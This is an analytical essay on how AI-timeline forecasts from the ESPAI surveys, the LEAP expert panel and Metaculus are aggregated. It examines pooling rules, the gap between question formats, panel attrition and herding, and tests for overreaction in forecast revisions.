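Years have no upper limit, so averaging them at a fixed probability lets a few people who write an absurdly large number, or mean "never", determine the result. In the raw 2023 answers, the average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI is 1,310 years, compared with a median of 20. For FAOL the average is about 784,000 years. Adamczewski found that only the median of years was usable.

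The median of years also gives the same curve as the median of probabilities. He suspects that this is a theorem but hasn't proved it. If we ignore ties and flat stretches in the curves, it follows because each person's probability only rises with time. A person is at 50% or more by 2070 if and only if they reach 50% no later than 2070, so half the group meets one condition exactly when half meets the other.

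### What can be said for each rule

The linear pool still works when some of the probabilities are zero. Its results also add up, so the average probability of HLMI arriving in the 2030s plus the average for the 2040s equals the average for the two decades together. Medians and geometric means of odds generally lack this property. One argument against the linear pool is Dietrich and List's point that its main justification is fairness, not accuracy.

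Taking the arithmetic mean of probabilities also distorts shifts, which is a serious drawback for anyone reading ESPAI as a time series. Suppose two people assign probabilities of 1% and 50% to HLMI by some date, and both then see a result with a Bayes factor of 2. They move to about 2% and 67%. The geometric mean of their odds doubles, matching the evidence. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities rises from 25.5% to 34.3%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.53. Whenever people start from different probabilities, arithmetic averaging understates the evidence they all received. The pooled HLMI forecast shifted by a factor of about 2 between 2022 and 2023. If most respondents were reacting to the same news, a typical respondent probably moved by more than that.

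One absurd answer can't move the median far, but the median can be unstable when a group splits into two camps of similar size. Suppose 51 people give FAOL by 2100 a probability of 2% and 50 people give it 98%. The median is 2%. If one person changes sides, the median becomes 98%, though the mean rises by less than one percentage point. The real situation is close to this. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of FAOL answers near zero and another near 100%, while HLMI answers were less polarised. The median FAOL date could therefore shift greatly even if the group's answers had barely changed overall.

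All of these rules, as used on ESPAI, give every respondent equal weight. Reviews of a small number of forecasts sometimes use unequal weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, had its staff judge how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated, and used those judgments as weights in a linear pool. Such weights would be hard to set for ESPAI, because its thousands of respondents are anonymous and have no track records.

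### Where the extra 26 years come from

Adamczewski's summary differs from the published one in three ways that affect the numbers: the curves, the pooling rule, and the merging of HLMI with FAOL.

| Question | Curve and pooling rule | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma, arithmetic mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma, arithmetic mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
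| Both together | Flexible, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His table gives 2110 as the 50% date for FAOL, while Grace and colleagues report 2116. This difference is small compared with everything else in the table.

The move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from adding the FAOL answers. Fewer people had answered about FAOL, so Adamczewski resampled to give those answers the same weight as the HLMI answers. Using the median made little difference, since the 50% dates were very similar to the published ones when he applied it to HLMI and FAOL separately.

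The pooling rule matters more at the two ends of the timeline. For every milestone Adamczewski checked, the median probability starts out below the mean and later overtakes it. In the raw answers, the mean probability of HLMI within ten years is 18.3% and the median is 10%, because a minority with very early dates pulls the mean up. If you think that minority has noticed something the others missed, the mean preserves their information, but you may prefer the median if you think they are just excitable. Either way, a claim that "AI researchers see a substantial chance of HLMI within a decade" depends heavily on this minority.

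Adamczewski has high confidence in the flexible curves, which change almost nothing, and moderate confidence in merging the two questions. He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and says he chose it only because it conveniently gives the same result from years and from probabilities. So 2073 isn't a correction of 2047. Instead of a single year, he recommends saying that researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103.

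### How far apart the respondents are

Earlier plots of the ESPAI results showed the pooled curve with a narrow band around it. The band is a 95% confidence interval for the mean, which AI Impacts obtains by repeatedly resampling the respondents, but readers could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. With more than a thousand respondents, the mean is precise however much they disagree. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole plot.

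Adamczewski instead shows the range covered by the middle half of respondents. For automation by 2048, a quarter of respondents give a probability below 1% and a quarter give one above 60%. For 2103, the middle half runs from 25% to 100%. He is very confident that showing this range is an improvement, more so than for any of his other changes.

Some of the spread arises because the combined sample mixes two question formats and two definitions. He concedes that a purist might say expert opinion is unstable here, rather than that experts disagree. But people who were asked identical questions also gave very different answers. Among ESPAI respondents asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, 15% said 4% or less and 15% said 75% or more.

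The 100% at the top of the range drew some scorn in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. One commenter said that at least a quarter of the respondents seemed certain of automation by 2103, and doubted that they were really experts. Another agreed that they were overconfident. That criticism is fair for respondents who typed "100%", but nobody can do that in the fixed-probabilities format. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance within 7 years and a 90% chance within 15 has not claimed certainty, but the curve fitted to those answers rounds to 100% by 2103.

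If one respondent's probabilities are about right, most of the others' must be badly wrong. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. Averaging works best when errors are unrelated and cancel out. Question format pushes everyone who gets the same format in the same direction, so a larger sample doesn't reduce that error.

### Years or probabilities, tasks or occupations

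In the 2023 survey, the fixed-probabilities answers alone put the 50% date for HLMI at 2040, and the fixed-years answers alone put it at 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines both sets, and it depends on AI Impacts having given each question format to half the sample.

The pattern recurs in every wave and across milestones. For retail salespeople, about half the people in the fixed-years format thought full automation was no more than 50% likely by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, only about 15% gave a 50% date after 2043. Nobody has established the cause. People may choose near, round numbers when asked for a year, and cautious, middling probabilities when given one. There is also no way yet to tell which format comes closer to what people would say after careful thought.

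The gap between tasks and occupations is larger, at 69 years in 2023. Part of it may come from other differences in how the survey sets up the two questions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question follows a series of questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation that will be among the last to be automated. A respondent who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will reasonably give a late date for automating all jobs.

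Both definitions in the survey include the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", so FAOL excludes the time society takes to adopt the technology. Many readers explain the gap by assuming that FAOL includes it. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, a trade-press article, describes a long lag between technical feasibility and social transformation, and Sarma and colleagues say that FAOL requires economic deployment. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction, which would help explain the gap. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, and Portfolio reports the same uncertainty about the 56-year gap in the 2024 wave.

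People who read about the results second-hand mostly don't learn that there were two questions. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the FAOL date. The sample is small, but it suggests that the earlier HLMI date has come to be treated as what AI researchers think, even though the same survey contains a much later date for nearly the same event. Adamczewski merges the questions partly to stop people from picking the one they prefer.

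One argument for merging is that AI Impacts already merges the two formats, and nobody complains that 17 and 34 years are answers to different questions. But equal weights are arbitrary. You might reasonably give the FAOL answers less weight because they are fewer, more polarised and more dependent on extrapolation, and the less weight they get, the closer the merged date moves from 2073 to 2047.

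The survey also gives a third date. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If you have worked in an area for ten years and it has covered a third of the distance, the remaining two thirds will take 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, or 2042. This method covers only the respondent's own area and ignores acceleration, but its date is much closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL date.

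### Which shifts survive a change of method?

The obvious test is to apply each method to all four waves and compare the shifts, but Adamczewski reanalysed only the 2023 answers. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* offers his code to anyone who wants it, and AI Impacts planned to use it for later waves. There seems to be no published comparison of all the waves under the alternative methods, though the published results give some partial answers.

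The shift towards earlier HLMI dates between 2022 and 2023 looks solid. Grace and colleagues' significance test used only the fixed-probabilities answers, so it didn't depend on merging the two formats. The fixed-years answers also moved earlier, to 34 years in 2023. Their 2022 figure must have been above the 37 years that Grace and colleagues report for both formats together, because the fixed-years format produced later dates in that wave too.

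Merging HLMI with FAOL would almost certainly leave that shift in place, since both dates moved earlier. Between 2016 and 2022, however, HLMI moved slightly earlier and FAOL much later, so whether researchers' timelines got shorter or longer depends on how much weight you give each question. The midpoint of the two dates is a crude substitute for a proper merged forecast. It was about 2099 in 2016, 2112 in 2022, 2082 in 2023 and 2070 in 2024. Adamczewski's proper calculation gives 2073 for 2023, so the levels are unreliable. On this measure, timelines moved about 13 years later between 2016 and 2022, a change that doesn't appear in the HLMI series alone.

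The most recent shift, from 2047 to 2042, is the least well supported. Portfolio reports both 2024 dates but not how AI Impacts pooled the answers. If AI Impacts switched to the median, the dates for 2023 and 2024 came from different methods. That alone is unlikely to explain the five-year shift, because the two methods gave very similar 50% dates for HLMI in 2023, but it could substantially affect any claim about the 10% or 20% date.

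Risk estimates are more sensitive than timelines to how the answers are summarized. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell while the median did not change, so whether there was a shift to explain depends on which statistic is used.

Comparisons between different surveys are worse, because the method usually changes along with the people. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that the median respondent, surveyed in 2012 or 2013, gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050. That range isn't directly comparable with ESPAI's dates of 2061 from 2016 and 2047 from 2023, although together they seem to show experts growing more doubtful and then changing their minds back. Müller and Bostrom reported a median of years, while ESPAI reports a linear pool of two question formats,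 one of which gives waits twice as long as the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports the median respondent's year, so its dates aren't directly comparable with ESPAI's headline dates either, even where the questions are alike.

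## The LEAP panel

Unlike ESPAI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) can show whether individual respondents changed their minds, because the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people about once a month and plans to repeat some questions every year. The panel began in June 2025, and the institute first repeated a question in spring 2026.

### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. Of these, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. About 1,400 members of the public also take part, and the institute knew from its earlier studies that many of them were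 diligent.

The institute invites experts by name, choosing people policymakers would be likely to consult. It pays them $2,000 for a full year of surveys and offers prizes for accuracy. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey of five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spends 90 minutes, far longer than ESPAI takes.

People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a longstanding interest in AI risk, made up 14% of the target group but 28% of the experts who answered the first survey. Staff of the top AI labs were underrepresented, at 18% of the target group and 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these imbalances, and the results barely changed.

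Reweighting can't recover what the missing lab staff know, though. Several panelists also skip questions they have inside information about. So LEAP misses some of the private evidence that would be most useful to an outsider, and shifts in its forecasts probably reflect mostly public news.

### What asking the same people again does not fix

Newcomers to the field can't cause a shift among people who answered both times, but some people drop out. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by another 4% by the third. The first drop may have been a little smaller, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts, 82% of the 339. In all, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first and eighth waves. If people who found AI overhyped were more likely to quit, the change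 among those who stayed would still be real, but it would be a poor guide to experts in general.

Practice is another problem, because a panelist who never missed a survey had answered about forty questions and written reasons for her answers before the eighth wave. That may have made her better at using probabilities, or simply made her think about AI far more than her colleagues do. She could also compare her forecasts with other panelists' once the institute had published them. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that giving everyone the same background material may produce correlated forecasts or echo chambers.

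The background material that panelists receive can also change. In the third wave, panelists forecast what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, after the institute had told them that the current share was 2%. The median expert forecast was 18%. A later revision of the study behind the 2% figure gives a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the institute repeats the question with the new figure, forecasts may rise just because the current share they were given has doubled.

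### One question, asked twice

In the repeated question, panelists forecast how much AI will have affected society by the end of 2040. They answer on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic.

| Level | Technology of the | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | month | a leading brand of windshield wipers |
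| 6 | year | the video recorder |
| 7 | decade | credit cards |
| 8 | century | electricity |
| 9 | millennium | agriculture |
| 10 | epoch | the rise of humans |

Each panelist divides 100% probability among the six levels. The panelist's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by those probabilities. Someone who puts 30% on level 7, 50% on level 8 and 20% on level 9 has an expected level of 7.9.

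The Forecasting Research Institute asked this in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. These are the average expected levels among people who answered both times:

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts' rise is as large as if each of them had moved 20 percentage points of probability up one level. The shift looks smaller at the top of the scale. Among all the experts in each wave, including those who answered only once, the average probability of level 9 or 10 rose from 32% to 35%, a Bayes factor of only 1.14.

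Another of the institute's figures makes the change look larger. Among experts who answered both times, the share who gave level 8 the highest probability rose from 38% to 53%. But a small change of opinion can change which level a panelist ranks first. A panelist who put 36% on level 7 and 34% on level 8 would switch by moving two points from level 7 to level 8, which would raise her expected level by only 0.02.

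The passage of time doesn't explain the rise, since it should slightly lower forecasts for a fixed date like 2040. Practice is also a weak explanation, since members of the public had the same practice and hardly changed their forecasts, though practice could affect experts differently.

The superforecasters' shift is harder to interpret. They started 0.36 below the experts and ended 0.17 below them, so the gap closed by about half. They may have responded more strongly than the experts to the same news. But they could also have seen that the experts' forecasts were higher, and some may have moved up for that reason.

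### Large movements around a small change

Individual forecasts changed more than the average suggests. The institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% came to expect much more of AI (a rise of more than one level), and 11% came to expect much less (a fall of more than one level). These shares may include the public, whose average moved least.

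Some of this change must be noise, because few people have a settled probability for each of six vaguely defined levels. If the changes follow a bell curve, the reported shares imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. Random errors of about 0.6 levels in each answer would produce all of that spread.

The average rise among experts and superforecasters is unlikely to be noise of this kind, because independent errors mostly cancel. With 264 people and a standard deviation of 0.9, the average change has a standard error of about 0.06, and the actual rise was at least 0.20. Either shared evidence or a shared mood could have caused the rise.

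We can also check whether individuals revised their estimates more than their learning could justify. For a rational forecaster, the expected squared change in an estimate equals the expected fall in its variance, so people who revise a lot should, on average, become a lot more certain. This equality follows from the martingale property, and Augenblick and Rabin use a version of it in their test for excessive movement.

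At least 26% of participants moved by more than one level, so the average squared change was more than 0.26. Suppose a typical panelist began with 25% on level 7, 50% on level 8 and 25% on level 9, which gives a variance of 0.5. To lose 0.26 of that, she would have to end with about 12%, 76% and 12%. That seems like far too much certainty to gain about 2040 in nine months. This is not proof, because a panelist who started less certain would have more variance to lose, and one big surprise can distort the average. But careful updating probably doesn't explain most of the movement.

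It is also unlikely to be all noise. An error of 0.6 levels means putting 60 percentage points of probability one level too high or too low, which is a lot for people who have thought about the question. Some panelists probably disagreed about what the news meant. For example, someone who had expected AI to do most office work by the spring of 2026 should have lowered her forecast, even though the year's progress impressed everyone else.

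Noise also causes regression to the mean. People whose first answers were unusually high tend to have erred upwards that day, and their errors are unlikely to be as large the next time. If half of the variance in the first answers was random error, people who started two levels above or below the average would move about one level towards it without changing their minds. A rise among the panel's sceptics is therefore evidence that they changed their minds only if it is larger than noise alone would produce. Regression to the mean can't explain why the superforecasters caught up with the experts, because random errors largely cancel in group averages.

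A third round would help distinguish noise from real changes of opinion. If the changes between the first two rounds were pure noise, the people who raised their forecasts the most would tend to lower them in the third, whereas people who had really changed their minds would tend to stay near their second-round forecasts.

### Forecasting your colleagues

The institute will never score the question about AI's impact, which it considers inherently subjective. It lets the panel decide the answers to some other broad questions. In the first wave, for example, it described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans in most fields. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had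 happened.

LEAP originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that LEAP hadn't asked anyone for that probability. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then worked out how much this discrepancy could matter.

Suppose you think rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

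The institute actually asked for something different again, a share of the panel. In another of titotal's examples, you expect 49 of 57 panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 to choose it otherwise. The institute penalizes the square of your error, so your best answer is about 35% of the panel. If it penalized the absolute error instead, your best answer would be about 20%. Under the institute's rule, your best answer equals your own 23% only if you expect the panel to be unanimous and right.

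Probably few panelists did this calculation. The scenario descriptions were several pages long, and one superforecaster admitted on the forum that he had misread the question. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress while others forecast the vote, so the average of 23% has no clear meaning.

The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But it defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct question would have no agreed answer to score. Ezra Karger, who helps to lead LEAP, added that even a stubborn panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens could give an informative forecast of colleagues' votes. He also said that the error had little effect on the main findings, which rest on many other questions.

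These are good reasons to ask about colleagues, but not to ask only about them. As titotal observes, two people could both forecast an even split, one because she thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and the other because she thinks her colleagues answer at random. He suggests also asking for each person's own probability, even though nobody can score it. That would add one question and remove most of the confusion.

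Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, so a panelist who expected less than that still had to choose "slow". The answers can't show how many panelists expected less.

### When will the panel say that AGI exists?

In the eighth wave, the institute used the same approach for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this will happen if it does. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labor.

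Experts gave a median probability of 80% that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, they gave median chances of 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a 50% date of 2047. Including the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century moves the experts' 50% date for AGI from 2050 to about 2057.

None of these dates shows a shift, because the institute's summary gives no earlier answers to the AGI question, despite its title, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A footnote also defines AGI differently, as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. If a later wave used that definition, the dates could change for that reason alone.

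When the institute repeats the question, panelists' answers could shift because their beliefs about their colleagues have changed, even if their beliefs about AI have not. Suppose you are 80% sure that a system will meet the definition by 2050. You think there is a 75% chance that a majority of the panel would acknowledge such a system, and a 5% chance that a majority would wrongly announce AGI if no system met the definition. Your answer for 2050 should be 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 5%, which is 61%. If you then learn that your colleagues are quicker to call things AGI than you thought, and raise the 75% to 90%, your answer becomes 73%.

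This makes herding difficult to detect. A panelist who copies the group on an ordinary question adds no information, but here the group's opinions are part of what she has to predict, so moving towards them may be correct. The current panel's opinions are weaker evidence about a vote in 2050, because many of the voters will be different people, but still some of the best evidence available.

The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, avoided part of this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to assume slow or rapid progress and then forecast other outcomes, so they didn't have to predict a vote (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The institute reported no repeated forecasts from that wave.

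### What panelists say moved them

LEAP also collects written explanations of people's forecasts. Panelists wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves, including over 600,000 from experts and superforecasters. The explanations show what sort of evidence people use to choose a number, though they may not explain why it differs from last year's.

One sort is events, such as Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model shortly before the ninth wave. In that wave, panelists forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds, and they interpreted Anthropic's decision differently. Those who expected an early restriction took it as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in, while those who expected a late one argued that governments have less need to act when companies hold back voluntarily.

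Some benchmark results between the two rounds of the impact question were large surprises. In the fourth wave, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that 33% was five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The result was still a surprise, but a smaller one than reaching the 2030 forecast within a few weeks would suggest.

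Another result came out during the eighth wave. METR, a research organisation, measures how long software tasks take a human expert and reports the longest tasks that AI can complete with a given success rate. When the survey opened, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Mythos. Some panelists may have seen this result before answering the impact question, while others answered before it was published. The institute has everybody's answers from 2025, so it could compare how far each group's answers have moved since then and estimate the effect of a single benchmark result.

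The institute's summaries of the fourth and ninth waves don't mention anyone who gave other people's forecasts as a reason for their own. This is only weak evidence that those forecasts had no influence, because the institute awards prizes for the best written reasons, and a forecaster who moved towards the median would probably not expect to win one by saying so.

Panelists also see other people's forecasts in the survey itself. Before they forecast how much of America's electricity AI would use, the institute showed them Epoch AI's estimate of around 10% by 2030 and forecasts from two official reports for data centers of all kinds. One report's range was 6.7% to 12% by 2028, and the other's was 4.6% to 9.1% in 2030. The median expert's forecast for AI in 2030 was 7%. The panelists may have reached that figure by their own reasoning. To find out, the institute would have to withhold the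 outside forecasts from a random half of the panel.

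## The Metaculus forecasts for general AI

LEAP panelists sometimes see an outside forecast before they answer. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website that anyone can join, people can nearly always see everyone's combined forecast before they answer. Two Metaculus questions from 2020 are about when general AI will arrive. The forecast dates have moved earlier, and journalists and policy analysts cite this as a sign that general AI is getting close.

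### How Metaculus computes a date

On a question about a date, each forecaster uses sliders to draw a probability curve, which she can change whenever she likes. To combine the curves, Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast, numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the nth one a weight proportional to e^√n. The date people quote is the median of the combined curve. By default, Metaculus leaves out forecasts by bots.

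These weights strongly favour recent forecasts. If 1,800 people have active forecasts, the newest 57 carry half the total weight, while the oldest 1,600 together carry about 8%. The combined forecast therefore responds quickly to news, but a few dozen people who forecast in the same week can move it a long way.

Metaculus also withdraws old forecasts, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. This works well for a question that runs for a year, but the two questions about general AI close around 2200, so 10% of their lifetime is about 18 years. A forecast from 2020 could stand until 2038, and it would not matter only because its weight would be tiny.

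When a question opens, Metaculus hides the combined forecast for a while so that the first few answers don't bias later ones. After that, everyone can see it unless they hide it in their settings. Almost everyone who now forecasts on the two questions can therefore see the crowd's date before giving their own.

### What counts as general AI

Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, wrote the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Metaculus counts a system as weakly general if it passes four tests that a typical college graduate would find easy. It must pass a Turing test at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot contest, and score at least 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. It must match a 75th-percentile student on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.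 It must also explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. A single unified system must do all of this and be able to explain its answers or describe what it is doing in the game.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has harder criteria. The system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation, with images and audio, in which expert judges try to expose it. It must also answer questions in dozens of academic subjects, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from instructions.

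Neither question is close to HLMI, so a Metaculus date that comes before ESPAI's is no sign that the two groups disagree.

### The dates since 2020

In early 2020, the crowd's date for weakly general AI was 2050. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news article from 2023, reports that it had reached October 2042 about a year before the article and then fell to January 2026. The date for the first general AI system fell from mid-2057 to October 2031. At one point the crowd expected weakly general AI even sooner, on 18 October 2025, according to the description of a betting market, Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*

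Saved copies of Metaculus pages give the later dates:

| Copy from | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| probably 2024 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
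| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The forecast date for weakly general AI moved later by 20 months between December 2024 and July 2026, then moved almost a year earlier by October. The forecast date for the first general AI system moved later by more than three years during 2025, and most of that change has since reversed.

In its latest forecast, Metaculus gives a 25% chance that weakly general AI arrived by 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. This could be reasonable, because Metaculus asks when a system met the criteria, even if the site settles the question much later, and some forecasters may think an existing system already qualifies. Others may not have updated an old forecast.

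### How a date can recede while AI improves

The passage of time alone can explain most of the later drift in the forecast for weakly general AI. The forecast date moved 20 months later in 19 months, so the crowd expected to wait about two years both at the start and at the end.

Time alone should have moved the date further than that. Some forecasters expect weakly general AI within months, while others expect it to take many years. Each month without it is evidence against the shorter forecasts but barely affects the longer ones, so the median date can move more than a month later with each month that passes.

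In August 2025, the Metaculus forecast gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. If you remove the probability on dates that had passed by late July 2026 and rescale the rest, the median moves to around the middle of 2029. The actual median forecast that July was earlier, August 2028. So the forecasters seem to have become more confident of fast progress, even though their published median had moved 16 months later. Part of the difference may come from people who left some probability on dates that had passed.

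The forecast date for the first general AI system moved 38 months later between February and October 2025. The same calculation on Metaculus's February curve gives a date near the end of 2031, so the passing months account for only roughly half of the change.

The question's strict criteria are a popular explanation for the later date, but they were just as strict when the date was moving earlier. They can only push the date later if forecasters hadn't read them carefully before, or have learned something about how Metaculus will interpret them. The criteria could still keep the question open long after AI can do everything on the list. AI companies train their models on enormous amounts of text, which may well include more than the ten SAT exams the question sets as a limit, and they have little reason to run the test on a model that meets that limit. One trader on the Manifold market bet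 against weakly general AI by the end of 2025 because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system.

The group of forecasters may also have changed. The number of people forecasting on the harder question grew from 1,499 in February 2025 to about 1,800 in October. If none of the earlier forecasters had revised their answers, the 300 newcomers would have had about 98% of the weight in the combined forecast. Many surely did revise, so the newcomers' real share was lower, but a shift could still come almost entirely from new people. Metaculus has each user's history and could calculate the change among people who forecast at both times, as LEAP does.

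It is also possible that the crowd went too far in early 2025 and then corrected itself. The same may be true of 2023, when the crowd gave a 50% chance that weakly general AI would arrive before January 2026. That month passed with the question still open, but this is weak evidence of a mistake. A sceptic who had given a 10% chance of arrival by then would have assigned 90% to the actual outcome, only 1.8 times the crowd's 50%.

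### A test for too much movement

There is a way to check for overreaction without knowing what the right forecast was. Augenblick and Rabin compare how much a person's probability moves with how much more certain she becomes. Let p be her probability for an event. They define

movement = the sum of (new p − old p)² over all her changes

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Uncertainty is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, take a single change from p to q. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

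(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Under the martingale property q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Suppose a forecaster's probability that general AI will arrive by 2030 goes from 20% to 50%, back to 20%, up to 50% and back to 20%. Each of the four changes is 0.3, so movement is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36. Her uncertainty is 0.16 at both the start and the end, so it has not fallen. A rational person who starts at 20% should expect total movement of only 0.16 by the time she learns the answer.

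One such path is only weak evidence against her. A rational forecaster at 20% can expect at most a 40% chance of reaching 50%, because 40% of 50% already accounts for the full 20%. From 50%, the chance of dropping to 20% is at most 62.5%. The whole path can therefore happen to a rational person up to one time in sixteen, and you probably noticed this one because it looked odd. Augenblick and Rabin recommend applying their standard test only when total movement across all the forecasts is at least 3, which would take about nine paths like this one.

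The test requires the probability of arrival by a fixed year, not a median date. Metaculus publishes quartiles, from which you can estimate the probability that the first general AI system will arrive by the end of 2030. Drawing straight lines between the quartiles gives about 52% in February 2025, 42% in August, 37% in October and 51% in October 2026.

Movement along this path is about 0.03, and uncertainty stayed near 0.25. So although the median moved about three years and then back again, the change in probability was fairly modest. The curve is nearly flat around 2030, so a small change in opinion moves the median a long way. A rational forecaster could easily have followed this path, though more frequent observations might show larger swings.

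People do overreact on questions that resolve. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others, and ordinary reporting errors were too small to explain the excess. In a large sports-betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal after they removed very short-term price changes. Individual overreactions may therefore largely cancel out in a crowd, though the bettors had money at stake and the games ended within hours.

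### What a visible forecast does

If forecasters overreact, their forecast will tend to jump and then partly reverse. If they underreact, successive moves will tend to go in the same direction, a pattern known as momentum. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If Metaculus users do the same, the forecast date should move too far on minor AI news and then move back, whereas after a big surprise it should move several times in one direction.

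Showing forecasters the crowd's forecast can also create momentum. Suppose the displayed forecast is 40% when important news comes out, and each forecaster working alone would now say 60%. Each anchors on the display and answers halfway between it and their own estimate. Once these answers dominate, the display rises to 50%. The next round of answers is 55%, and the round after that is 57.5%. Someone watching the display would see three rises after one piece of news, and might update three times.

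It is unclear whether this happens on Metaculus. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for herding on the site and found little, although forecasters did favour answers near the median. That preference is hard to interpret, because people with the same information should give similar answers even without herding. There seems to be no published test for momentum or reversal in the two general-AI series, and a handful of saved dates is too few to run one.

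The scoring system makes copying attractive. In the discussion under *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard*, Metaculus staff agreed that someone who always copied the crowd would get a high Baseline score, which compares a forecaster with an impartial baseline. They said that hiding the crowd's forecast at first reduces the problem somewhat. This initial hiding can't help much on a question that has been open for six years. Copying also does more harm under recency weighting, because the copied forecast counts as the newest one and adds weight to the crowd's old view, even though nobody has reconsidered it.

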